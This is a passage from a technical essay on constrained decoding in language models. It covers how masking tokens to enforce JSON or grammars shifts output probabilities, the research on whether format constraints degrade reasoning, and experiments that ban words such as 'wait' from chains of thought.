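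The formula comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two, and after masking that ratio is 1/Z for every token that remains:

```
KL(q || p) = sum of q(v) × log( q(v) / p(v) ) over v in A = log(1/Z) = -log Z
```

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, point out that no other distribution over the allowed tokens diverges less from the original than the masked one, so masking is the smallest change that enforces the rule at a single step. They add up the divergence at each step over a whole reply, average the total over masked outputs, and call this average the "projection tax".

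In the example about 91, the pushes are as follows.

| Step | Z | Push in nats |
|---|---|---|
| opening brace | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| key "prime" | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| true or false | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| total | 0.0135 (product) | 4.31 |

The total push is the logarithm of 74, the average number of attempts the unmasked model would need to produce a permitted reply. Nearly all of it falls on the brace and the key, which carry no information about 91.

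Small changes at each step don't necessarily add up to the smallest change overall. In the five-digit example, masking shifts the distribution by 2.77 nats on the path to 00000 and not at all on the others, an average of 1.39. Conditioning shifts it by only 0.63 nats, the logarithm of 32/17.

A large total doesn't mean that the mask has distorted the odds among permitted answers, either. The total for 91 is three times the average for the five-digit strings, yet the mask leaves the odds of "true" to "false" at three to two, exactly as conditioning would. Both replies pass through the same brace and the same key, so the formula divides both by the same number, and the odds would change only if that number differed between them.

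A small total divergence is more informative. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) applies a standard inequality to the text inside a JSON field. If scores run from 0 to 1, a mask can change the average score by at most the square root of half the divergence. A divergence of 0.02 nats therefore limits the change to 0.10. A divergence of 4.31 nats gives 1.47, which sets no limit because the average can't change by more than 1.

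Reddy and colleagues think a large push also does harm because the network has to continue from an opening to which it assigned a low probability. They asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and masked the reply so that it could contain only the answer. The model output 27, with a probability of 0.46. When it first wrote an unmasked draft and then filled in the same format with the draft in view, it gave the correct answer, 14, a probability of almost 1.

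The draft made the format more likely, as Reddy and colleagues intended, but it also supplied the working. The wrong answer suggests that the working mattered, since 27 is the value of 2x − 1, where the model seems to have stopped one step early. Forced text can still affect what follows. Le found that changing only the wording of a forced key could raise or lower accuracy, depending on the model.

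### Restoring the odds

Park and colleagues call sampling from the conditioned distribution "grammar-aligned decoding". To do this exactly, the software should multiply each token's probability at each step by the chance that the unmasked model, continuing from that token, would produce a permitted text. Plain masking replaces this chance with 1 wherever it is above zero. Computing the true chance would require the probabilities of all possible continuations, and there are far too many to run.

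Their algorithm, ASAp, estimates the chances from the answers it samples. It first writes a complete answer with plain masking, then adds up the probability that the mask removed along the way and lowers its estimates to match. After writing 00000 once in the five-digit example, it would estimate the chance of success for an opening 0 at only 1/16, and its next sample would follow the correct odds. Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values. However, the first answer is no better than with ordinary masking, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports that convergence can take thousands of samples to begin. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that convergence is slow because the algorithm has to encounter each kind of error before it can adjust for it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with the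 length of the text.

AdapTrack corrects the answer while the model is still writing it. In the PyTorch example, once the model has written "matrix_", the mask forbids nearly everything it would write next. The software recalculates the probability of having opened with "matrix", which drops from 60.46 to 0.55 percent. It keeps the opening with a probability of about 0.9 percent, the ratio of those two numbers, and otherwise deletes it and picks a different first token. Li and colleagues compare this to a programmer who remembers that a function has moved, deletes the half-typed name and starts again. Their proof covers only the outputs that the software has explored before stopping. In their main tests, the method needed about 20 to 60 percent more runs of the network than plain masking.

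Özgü and colleagues do this work before the model is in use. For each grammar, they have the model write 1,000 texts without a mask, record which ones fit the grammar, and train a small statistical model to predict a fit from the position in the grammar and the candidate token. During generation, the software adds the logarithm of this prediction to the logit of each allowed token. On 12 of 14 grammars for short logical formulas, a simple version of the method came closer to the conditioned distribution than plain masking did, and it was slightly faster. It also did much better than ASAp, but they stopped ASAp after 100 samples, and it can need thousands. Results on four database queries were mixed, and plain masking was closest on one.

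Another failure is that a masked model can keep opening valid new braces until it reaches its length limit without finishing its output. Dang, Song and colleagues address this in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* with a mask that also checks whether the text can still end within the limit. To correct the probabilities that masking distorts, they generate several candidate texts in parallel and repeatedly drop the less promising ones.

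None of these methods would help with 91. They restore the odds among permitted answers, but masking already gives "true" and "false" the odds that conditioning requires, and the grammar doesn't permit a reply that includes the calculation.

### Does a distribution amount to an intention?

Li and colleagues say that masking distorts the model's "output intent". They define a constraint as faithful to that intent if it leaves the ratio of probabilities between any two permitted outputs unchanged. If these ratios captured an intention, a mask that changed them would thwart something the model was trying to do, which would support describing forbidden continuations as suppressed thoughts.

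The phrase suits the PyTorch example. The model's two most likely completions both compute a rank, so it is natural to say that the model meant to compute a rank and the mask made it compute a power. Respecting the ratios also helped in practice. In a test that Li and colleagues built from renamed functions, AdapTrack raised one model's rate of correct completions from 18 to 55 percent.

But the definition also applies when the model has nothing to intend. The model that writes five random digits has no preference for any string, yet by this definition masking distorts its "intent" by a factor of 16. The definition can also be satisfied when the mask changes the outcome completely. In the example about 91, the ratio of "true" to "false" is intact, but without the mask the model would probably have worked out that 91 is not prime. If the model intended anything, it was probably to check the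 number before answering, and the definition leaves this out because it compares only permitted replies.

A model's unmasked output can differ from the answer its reasoning supports. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of four names. For Selina, Tasha, Jarrod and Maddy, one model correctly listed a, a, d and y, but then wrote "aaday". With a mask that limited the answer to four letters, it wrote "aady". If the written reasoning is the best evidence of what the model meant to answer, then the mask helped it give that answer. However, the developer had the advantage of knowing how many letters the answer needed.

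Matching the model's own probabilities more closely does not always produce better answers. On one task in *GrammarRL* (2026), none of the methods that drew ten samples and corrected for the bias of masking did meaningfully better than taking the most likely allowed token at each step.

It is safer to read "output intent" as a name for the unmasked model's odds among permitted outputs. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) similarly limits a mask's guarantee to what the software can produce, "not what the model prefers". Even with "rank" at 99.59 percent, the network could have predicted the word by copying it from the line directly above, where the user had named the function matrix_rank. The output probabilities can't show whether the network had already settled on computing a rank when it produced "matrix", because that depends on its internal states.

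## Does enforcing a format make models reason worse?

Researchers have mostly studied the effects of masking by counting correct answers. The first experiments, in 2024, suggested that structured output badly damages reasoning. Researchers later varied the prompt and the mask separately and found that most of the damage comes from asking for a format, whether or not software enforces it. Accuracy falls most when the format leaves the model no room to work through the problem before answering.

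### The 2024 experiments

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared plain-text replies with three kinds of structured output. The loosest let the model answer in plain text and then convert its answer to the required format. In a stricter kind, the prompt asked for JSON, XML or YAML, but nothing enforced the request. The strictest was JSON mode, a setting on commercial services that they assumed works by masking.

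They tested five models of the time on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, with nine wordings of each prompt. The reasoning tasks included GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and Last Letter, in which the model joins the last letters of several names. The classification tasks included DDXPlus, in which the model reads a patient's details and picks one of 49 diseases. The table gives the average percentage of right answers for three of the models.

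| Task | Model | Plain text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| GSM8K | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| GSM8K | LLaMA 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Last Letter | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Last Letter | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Last Letter | LLaMA 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| DDXPlus | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
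| DDXPlus | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
| DDXPlus | LLaMA 3 8B | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

JSON mode lowered every reasoning score in the table and raised every diagnosis score. Tam and colleagues suggest that having fewer possible answers helps a model classify.

Tam and colleagues also found a simple reason for the collapse on Last Letter. In JSON mode, every one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies put the answer before the reasoning, so the model had to answer without any written working, as in the example about 91. This fits the description "prevented", because the steps that the answer depended on had not happened when the model wrote it. Most of the loss disappeared when they tried a newer model, GPT-4o mini, with a service that enforces a full schema. The newer model scored 91.7 percent on GSM8K with the schema, against 94.6 in plain text, and did slightly better on Last Letter with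 the schema than in plain text.

In *Say What You Mean*, a reply published by .txt, a company that sells structured generation, Kurt objected that the structured and unstructured runs used different prompts. The JSON-mode prompt that Kurt found in the published data for Last Letter included the instruction "You must use the tool", but didn't mention JSON, a schema or any particular tool. Kurt also pointed out that JSON mode doesn't guarantee anything about the output, and thought it relied on training rather than strict masking. If so, some of the worst scores in the table may not measure the effect of masking.

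Kurt's other main objection was to how Tam and colleagues extracted answers, by having a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, read each reply. On one recorded set of plain-text replies, a strict search pattern found correct answers in 35 percent, Claude in 57 percent, and a looser set of patterns that Kurt wrote by hand in 61 percent. The choice of extraction method could therefore change a score by more than 20 points. Tam and colleagues had argued that parsing failures were not the main problem, since LLaMA lost about 40 points on Last Letter in JSON even though almost all its replies parsed. But about 60 percent of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies on GSM8K failed to parse, and its score there fell from 86.5 to 23.4.

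Kurt repeated the three reasoning tasks with LLaMA 3 8B and better prompts. Masking raised accuracy from 77 to 78 percent on GSM8K, from 73 to 77 on Last Letter, and from 41 to 44 on the third task, tracking objects through a series of swaps. This is good evidence that masking doesn't have to hurt accuracy, but weak evidence that it helps, because Kurt tested only one model and the gain on Last Letter is six questions out of 150. Kurt's company also has an interest in the result.

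In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen and colleagues found more mistakes in the 2024 prompts. Some had instructions to choose from four options but listed seven, and some of the worked examples for the swapping task were for a different task. These errors make the scores less reliable, though they don't obviously favour plain text over JSON.

### Separating the request from the mask

Lee and colleagues designed *The Format Tax* to find out where the loss comes from. They tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, and four commercial ones. The models had to reply in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX (the last two are notations for laying out documents). The reasoning tests were 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. Each format had a place for reasoning before the answer, so the models could write out their working, which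 the schema for 91 did not allow. In the main tests, the models had no separate chain of thought.

Each model answered the same questions in free text, then with a prompt that requested the format, and then with the same prompt and a mask. Comparing the first two sets of answers measures the effect of requesting the format, and comparing the last two measures the effect of enforcing it.

Lee and colleagues ran six open models on three tests in four formats, for a total of 72 combinations. They found a statistically significant effect in 39. In 36 of those, the effect was already present when the model was asked for the format without a mask, and in the other three it appeared only with the mask. On average, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and the mask by 1.6. Most of the loss remained when the prompt also included examples or a description of the schema.

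The mask mattered more in some cases than these averages suggest. On the mathematics problems with JSON, the six open models lost an average of 6.6 points without the mask and 11.0 with it. The mask added a sizeable 4.4 points to the loss, but the request for JSON still accounts for more than half of the total.

Format requests also affected writing. When Lee and colleagues asked five models for essays and other texts in LaTeX, without a mask, the quality scores fell by 5 to 16 points. The judge was another language model, which might have given lower scores because of the markup, but the scores hardly changed when the researchers removed the markup and had it judge the prose alone.

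A request for a format changes the network's input but does not forbid anything, so there is no masked continuation to consider. For most of the loss that Lee and colleagues measured, it therefore makes no sense to ask whether a mask suppressed a thought or prevented it.

The request for a structured reply seems to change the reply's length. In about 110,000 pairs of replies to the same question, 71 percent of the structured replies were shorter than the free ones, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Questions that a model had answered correctly in free text were most likely to go wrong when the length changed greatly. More than 40 percent of those answers became wrong both when the structured reply was far shorter and when it was far longer. The pattern was almost the same with and without the mask.

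Shorter working probably explains much of the loss, but the evidence for this is only a correlation. The models also sampled one reply per question at random, so some answers would have changed on a second attempt in the same format. About 24 percent of the right answers became wrong under the request alone, which would have lowered accuracy by about 15 points if no other answers had changed. Accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so many wrong answers must have become right.

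A format can even improve reasoning. On the logic puzzles, one open model tended to begin its free replies with a table and fill it in before working through the clues. In the JSON format's reasoning field, it went through the clues in order and did better. When replying freely, another model gave up on 16 percent of the puzzles and guessed, but the required reasoning field made it attempt them.

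Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, showed almost no loss when asked for structured output, with average changes between +1.2 and +2.5 points. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points without a mask and 8.0 with one. These are small models from only three companies, but the results show that asking for structured output does not have to reduce accuracy. Lee and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models did better because of training on structured output or for some other reason.

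GPT-5.4 nano is also the most striking case of harm from a mask. On the mathematics problems, it lost only 2.7 points when the prompt asked for XML, but 59.4 points when a mask enforced it. Its replies shrank from 130–200 tokens to 50–90, and it wrote placeholders instead of answers, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The JSON mask did no such harm to this model. With the same XML prompt and mask, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7 percent, while GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5. Lee and colleagues therefore suspect that the newer model's training on structured output concentrated on JSON.

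The XML grammar had a reasoning field that accepted any text without angle brackets. The mask therefore allowed nearly every calculation the model could have written, but the model still didn't write one. So a mask can stop a model from reasoning without forbidding the reasoning, by putting the model into a text that it tends to continue badly.

### How scoring changes the result

In *Constrained Decoding* (October 2026), Nguyen and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They tested eleven open models and found that masking matched or improved accuracy when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. They distinguish three kinds of constraint. A format constraint fixes only the layout, such as a JSON object whose answer field can hold any text. A validity constraint also rules out answers that cannot be right, such as a five-letter answer when the task is to join the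 last letters of four names. A reasoning constraint forces the model to reason in a certain way, for instance by opening with "Let's think step by step".

Format constraints had little effect on models that already followed the format. When models reasoned freely and then gave a short JSON answer, the constraint changed the Last Letter score by 1.2 points or less for nine of ten models. When models had to put their reasoning inside the JSON, the constraint changed some models' scores much more. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 23.1 to 86.7 percent, while Qwen3-8B stayed at 75.6 percent.

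Validity constraints helped more reliably. In the set-up with free reasoning, restricting the answer to one of four letters raised scores by 1.0 to 17.4 points over the format constraint alone. Reasoning constraints had mixed effects. The forced opening raised one model's score on competition mathematics from 81.9 to 84.3 percent and lowered another's from 62.2 to 55.6 percent.

These results conflict less with those of Lee and colleagues than they seem to, because the two teams count right answers differently. Lee and colleagues accept a correct answer even if the reply breaks the format. Nguyen and colleagues count it as wrong if the program can't parse the reply, even if the reply is valid JSON inside a code block. By their count, Gemma 2 9B scored zero on GSM8K when it had to reply in JSON without a mask, and 86.7 percent with one. The same model scored 82.9 percent when it could reason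 freely first, so it could already do the arithmetic, and what the mask corrected was its formatting.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested small models of the kind that might run on a phone. The main experiment compared a prompt that asked for JSON with a mask that allowed only an answer field. Across three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, the mask raised the share of valid replies from 61.5 to 100 percent, but the share with a right answer fell from 19.7 to 11.0 percent. Two of the models lost accuracy, while the third, SmolLM2, gained because it was poor at producing JSON unaided. Accuracy in a model with 3 billion parameters fell from 39.0 to 23.7 percent.

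In two-step arithmetic, the mask's measured effect depends heavily on the scoring. If any correct answer counts, the mask lowered the score from 32.2 to 5.3 percent. If the reply must also fit the schema, the mask raised the score from 3.3 to 5.3 percent. The stricter count suits a developer whose program can't read malformed replies. The looser count is better for judging whether thoughts were lost, since a right answer in the wrong format still shows that the model found it. Nearly all the right answers in the unmasked runs came in replies that broke the schema. We would expect this if the models needed to write working that the schema did not allow, though small models also break JSON for other reasons.

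Strict scoring can also hide a loss of reasoning. In the October study, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 192 tokens and scored zero when the Last Letter prompt asked for JSON without a mask. With the mask, it averaged 73 tokens and scored 9.8 percent, which counts as a gain. When it could reason freely before the masked answer, it averaged 157 tokens and scored 65.2 percent. Some of the 192 tokens may have been repetition, because models often wrote out their reasoning and then summarised it inside the JSON. But the mask apparently replaced long replies in an unusable format with short, usable ones that were mostly wrong.

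Ray's best-known result is harder to interpret. A model with 1.5 billion parameters had to turn meeting requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5 percent of 200 entries right when the prompt asked for JSON, and 48.0 percent when a mask enforced the schema. In one case, a request for a 30-minute meeting produced a valid entry for 180 minutes. All 104 errors with the mask had the wrong duration.

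Yet all the unmasked replies were already valid. If the mask had permitted them all and the prompt had been the same, there would have been almost nothing to remove, and the score should have barely changed. Nguyen and colleagues proved that masking never makes a permitted reply less likely. So something else must have differed. For example, the grammar may have required a particular spacing or order of fields that the validity check did not. Ray attributes such effects to the whole serving system, not just the model, and found that SmolLM2's accuracy changed when a different program applied the mask. The result is a useful warning to developers, but it doesn't tell us much about masking in general.

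### A limit on what a short answer can compute

A mathematical result also suggests that models will reason worse when a grammar permits only an answer. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) proves that restricting a model to a finite list of answers limits the problems it can solve. The proof concerns whole classes of problems, which a street map can illustrate.

Suppose a model reads a list of one-way streets and has to say whether a driver can get from A to B. If the grammar permits only "yes" or "no", and each is a single token, the network produces the whole reply in one run.

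In that one run, the input passes through a fixed number of layers, one after another, however big the map is. Each layer does many calculations in parallel. The proof relies on earlier work showing that a circuit of threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on, can reproduce such a run. A bigger map may need more gates, but the longest chain of gates from input to output stays the same length. TC0 is the class of problems that these circuits can solve.

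The street problem is one of the hardest in another class, NL, which contains the problems a machine can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess. Computer scientists widely believe that NL contains problems outside TC0. If they are right, the street problem is one of them, so no circuit of this kind can solve it for maps of every size, and neither can a language model with a fixed number of layers if it must answer at once. The same holds if the model must choose from a finite list of answers, because the length of the longest answer limits how many times the network runs and therefore its total depth.

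Writing out the steps removes the limit. Each token the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so a thousand tokens of working give it a thousand runs in sequence. The model can list the places a driver can reach directly from A, then the places reachable from those, and so on until it finds B or runs out of new places.

To make this precise, Banerjee and colleagues use Turing machines, simple abstract computers that can carry out any algorithm. For any Turing machine, there is a language model that can imitate it by writing one token for each of its steps. They prove that this still works with a mask, as long as the grammar allows a stretch of reasoning before the answer:

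```
permitted reply = reasoning + answer
```

So the limit comes from a lack of room for reasoning, and a mask that leaves enough room does not impose it.

The theorem concerns only inputs of unlimited size. For maps below a given size, a large enough network could in principle answer correctly in one run, just as it could store the fact that 91 is not prime. The proof also covers only finite lists of answers, whereas a schema with a free-text field permits infinitely many. The positive half shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training will produce it. Many current models write an unmasked chain of thought before the masked answer, so they have the extra steps that the theorem requires.

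Within that scope, this is the strongest argument for "prevented". If the belief about the two classes is correct, then for some maps a network that must answer at once can't work out the right answer before it replies, so the mask can't have suppressed that conclusion.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

If masked answers are worse because they lack written reasoning, they should be about as accurate as unmasked answers that also lack it. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems whose answers are formulas. Averaged over their nine models, accuracy was 28.3 percent with the mask, 27.0 percent without it when the prompt did not ask for reasoning, and 31.6 percent without it when the prompt did. The mask did not reduce accuracy compared with direct answers, but it removed the benefit of written reasoning.

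Their own method, also called CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces a marker that opens a formula. The software then enforces the grammar only until the closing marker. This brought the average to 36.7 percent, higher than when the model wrote freely throughout, partly because fewer formulas contained syntax errors. The exact figures deserve some caution because Nguyen and colleagues found, in *Thinking Before Constraining*, that some of this dataset's reference answers were inconsistent with the questions.

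In another CRANE test, models translated English statements into formal logic. The grammar allowed comments, so a model could reason in them while the mask was on. With the mask on from the first token, all three models did at least as well as when they reasoned without it, and one model's score rose from 18.7 to 28.1 percent.

Ray found a similar pattern in a comparison of four models. With a schema that had only an answer field, the models were right 26.8 percent of the time, compared with 31.5 percent for a prompt without a mask. Adding a field for the model's reasoning to the schema raised accuracy to 36.5 percent, and letting the model solve the problem first and applying the schema afterwards raised it to 40.7 percent. Ray gave each model only 20 examples of each type of task, so the exact differences are uncertain, but the order is what we would expect from the theorem.

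Lee and colleagues tried two ways of separating reasoning from formatting. In the first, the model answered in free text and then rewrote its answer in the required format. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and reduced it in two. In the second, they turned on the model's chain of thought, which improved accuracy in 43 combinations and reduced it in 11. Part of the improvement may come from extra computation, since a second pass gives the model a chance to correct itself. But when structured and free answers both followed a chain of thought, the loss of accuracy from the format nearly disappeared. The length of the chain of thought depended mainly on the question and hardly on the format.

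The most direct evidence that a mask can prevent reasoning comes from *Thinking Before Constraining*, in which Nguyen and colleagues varied when the mask starts. One version of their method imposes the grammar at the first opening brace, and the other waits until the model is about to end its reply. The earlier start, which cuts some of the reasoning short, reduced accuracy on GSM8K by more than 30 percent relative to the later one but made little difference to classification.

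Both versions used the same models and prompts, so the loss can't come from a request for JSON. The models had begun to work through the problem, and without the interruption they would have reached the right answer more often. Classification hardly suffered, which supports this explanation, because a model can often classify a text without writing out steps.

### Why lower accuracy does not show suppression

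A mask can suppress a thought only if the thought has already formed. We can't tell from a drop in test scores whether it did, because the scores depend only on final answers and could drop by the same amount either way.

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to classify film reviews with exactly one word, "Positive" or "Negative". They then masked both words and allowed only ten alternatives, such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing". Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 92.6 percent with the original labels to 83.4 percent with the alternatives. The other three models lost 5.6 to 8.8 points.

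The mask could not have affected how well the network understood the review. The network performed the same computation with either set of permitted words up to the first token of the reply, and that token largely determines the verdict. The drop in performance must come from how the network's scores were converted into a choice among the permitted words. The network might have scored "Positive" above "Negative" but scored "Critical" highest among the alternative words, for instance because "Critical" is common in film reviews.

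This is the closest these experiments come to suppression. The network had processed the whole review, and its scores favoured the right label before the mask removed it. In most cases, the model still expressed the verdict with another word. The experiment doesn't show whether a higher score for the right label amounts to a judgement about the film.

In the example about 91, by contrast, the mask allowed the right answer, so a network that had found the factors and could use them could have given it. When a mask permits the right answer and accuracy still falls, the more likely explanation is that the network had not worked out the answer. This supports "prevented", or the possibility that the model took a worse course, as GPT-5.4 nano did when it wrote placeholders. Suppression is still possible, because the network might have partly represented the factors without using them. Researchers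 would have to examine its internal states to find out.

An unchanged score doesn't rule out suppression either. A model might have been about to say that a question was ambiguous or that it was unsure of its answer. If the mask blocked that remark and the model then gave the expected answer, the benchmark would still count the answer as correct.

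## Masking words inside the chain of thought

When a schema leaves no room for working, a model loses every step of its reasoning, so we can't tell from the result whether any particular words mattered. Several teams have run narrower experiments, letting models reason at length before answering but masking certain words in the reasoning, such as "wait", or everything in English. If a chain of thought is thinking, as the text definition holds, these masks act on the thinking directly.

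### The paraphrase test

One way to interpret such experiments is a paraphrase test. Researchers forbid the words a model usually uses for a reasoning step, then check whether the step still appears in the text it writes instead. If it appears in other words, the mask removed only the usual wording, but if it disappears, the mask may have removed the thinking as well.

Suppose a model reasons freely about whether 91 is prime, and a mask forbids "Let me check". The model might still find the factors by writing "Trying small divisors: 7 times 13 is 91". Or it might write "91 is odd and doesn't end in 5, so it is prime", in which case the mask seems to have prevented the calculation.

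The test is more informative when the step still appears despite the mask. If the step is missing, it may have been unnecessary, or the network may have carried it out without writing it down. If the model also gets more answers wrong, the step probably helped it answer correctly. Random sampling also makes the results harder to interpret. A model that samples its words at random will reason differently on a second attempt even without a mask, so researchers need either many attempts or a way to compare two continuations of exactly the same text.

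### Banning "wait"

Models trained to reason at length often write "wait" or "hmm" and go back over a calculation, or write "alternatively" and try another method. In *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a mask called NoWait to find out whether models need these words. They ran the open-weight model QwQ-32B on a set of competition problems 32 times and collected frequent words from its reasoning. The final list of 17 words includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", as well as "but", "however", "maybe", "check" and "verify".

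For each model, they then searched the vocabulary for every token that contained one of these words. They manually removed accidental matches, such as "Ohio", which contains "oh", and gave the remaining tokens a large negative logit.

The researchers tested three models on three sets of mathematics competition problems. With the mask, the models wrote 13 to 31 percent fewer tokens, and the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of 6. The smaller changes in accuracy mean little. On AIME 2024, one of the harder sets, each model attempted 30 problems five times, so two points is three attempts out of 150.

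Removing the reasoning had a much bigger effect on accuracy than removing these words. With a prompt designed to make the models skip their reasoning and a limit of 10,000 tokens, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 81 to 25 percent for Qwen3-32B and from 73 to 47 percent for QwQ-32B. With NoWait, the same models scored 83 and 71 percent.

In one algebra problem, Qwen3-32B clearly still checked its work when a mask prevented it from writing "check" or "verify". It discarded a false root and substituted its solution back into both original equations. Without the mask, it worked through essentially the same algebra five times, with remarks such as "let me check again". The mask removed this repetition, which wasn't needed to reach the answer.

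A less reassuring example comes from QvQ-72B-Preview, a model that can process images and video. It had to say how a pendulum's energy changes after a woman in a video adds an item to her experiment. Without a mask, it wrote 2,119 tokens and brought up the conservation of energy straight after the words "Wait a minute". With the mask, it wrote 445 tokens. In the shortened transcript that Wang, Feng and colleagues print, it describes the video and then answers, without any physics. Both times, it chose the option that the energy stays the same.

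The team considers the masked version more streamlined. But it seems to omit the step that would have justified the answer, and the score doesn't reflect that omission because both versions gave the same answer. With the mask, both models they tested lost accuracy on all four image benchmarks, mostly by 4 points or less. The largest loss was 7 points, on a benchmark where the mask also cut the reasoning by 60 percent.

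The mask hurt distilled models more. These models learn to reason by imitating the text of a stronger model, whereas Qwen3-32B had learned through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and the successful kinds become more likely. Three smaller distilled models from the same family lost about as little as Qwen3-32B on the easiest problems, but more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. Wang, Feng and colleagues think the ban breaks up a structure that these models copied as a whole, so they fail to check their work on hard problems. If that is right, the same mask can remove an expression in one model and a step of reasoning in another. But the distilled models are also smaller, which may account for part of the difference.

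### Are these words special?

If accuracy falls after a ban on "wait", the cause could be the loss of checking or the less natural writing that any ban produces. A ban on ordinary words might do the same damage. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested this with controls. They masked about 30 "markers", words that often open a sentence of reflection and are more common in replies that contain reflection. Their list is broader than NoWait's and includes "I", "we", "let", "try" and "test", so a model could not write "Let me check".

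Since a marker may consist of several tokens, the mask has to keep track of the text. At each step, it forbids a token only if that token would complete a banned word:

```
forbidden at step t = the last token of each banned word
                      whose earlier tokens have just appeared in the text
```

Yu and colleagues give the example of "Alternatively" split into three tokens. The model can write the first two, but the mask blocks the third. As with "matrix_rank", the mask acts after the model has begun a word, which it then cannot finish. By that point the missing token would usually have most of the probability, and the fragment remains in the network's input. If a marker is a single token, the mask acts before any of the word appears.

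For comparison, the team masked a list of randomly chosen words, such as "small", "first" and "total", and lists of words that occurred about as often as the markers. They tested two distilled models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, on four benchmarks. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro cover many subjects, while AIME 2024 and GSM8K test mathematics. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on the first try, averaged over five runs.

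| Benchmark | Model | No mask | Markers masked | Random words masked | Equally frequent words masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.5B | 28.0 | 28.5 | 25.7 | 27.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1.5B | 7.7 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 1.5B | 15.1 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| GSM8K | 1.5B | 78.6 | 75.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 7B | 63.7 | 66.0 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 7B | 38.7 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 39.4 |
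| AIME 2024 | 7B | 21.6 | 23.4 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| GSM8K | 7B | 91.2 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 88.4 |

Masking the markers raised the score in five of the eight rows and lowered it in three, but it scored higher than both controls in every row. Yu and colleagues conclude from this that the markers have a specific role in organising visible reflection. I think the table supports the more modest conclusion that a model can do without "hmm" more easily than without "first" or "total", which are useful words in a calculation.

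The worst result came from the 1.5B model, whose AIME 2024 score fell from 15.1 to 10.1 when the mask covered checking words. The score fell to 10.0 in the control, which masked equally frequent ordinary words, so the loss may have nothing to do with checking.

The gains need similar caution. Yu and colleagues stopped every reply at 4,096 tokens, whereas the larger models in the NoWait study averaged more than 12,000 tokens on AIME 2024 without a mask. Many replies may therefore have hit the limit before reaching an answer, and a mask that shortens the reasoning could raise the score simply because more replies finish.

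The team also counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was correct. By this measure, masking the markers raised the 7B model's AIME score from 48.1 to 58.8 percent, and the 1.5B model gained 1 point instead of losing accuracy. The smaller model could therefore still reach correct solutions without the markers, but less often on the first try.

### Checking without the markers

Yu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to test whether the models still reflected on their work. It sorted the replies by whether the model checked its answer after reaching it, checked its reasoning along the way, did both, or did neither. On GSM8K, almost none of the 7B model's reflective replies became unreflective when the mask was on. Those that changed category mostly moved from one kind of reflection to another.

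In one masked reply to a GSM8K problem, the model flagged a possible mistake, wrote "Rereading the problem", and pointed out that it had left out one person's apples. It then changed its answer from 170 to 350. This clearly passes the paraphrase test, since the new words introduced a check that changed the result.

The team also tried asking the models, without a mask, to use formal language and avoid the listed words. This sometimes made "wait" more frequent on MMLU-Pro, and on GSM8K it made most of the 7B model's reflective replies unreflective. The mask had kept the words out and left the checking in place. The difference fits the evidence about formats, where asking usually did more harm than enforcing. A request for formal language changes the input from the start, and a model may take it as a request for a textbook solution, which doesn't usually include second thoughts.

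These results show that the masked model kept the habit of checking its work, but not whether it checked the same thing it would have checked after "wait". The judge sorted whole replies and did not match individual steps, and each reply was a new random sample. The judge may also make mistakes, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge.

### Masking a whole language

Masking a language ought to be a mild test, because a translation is a much closer paraphrase than most. In principle, a model can express any step of a mathematical argument as well in Chinese as in English. But some bilingual models switch between the two as they reason. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a mask prevents this switching.

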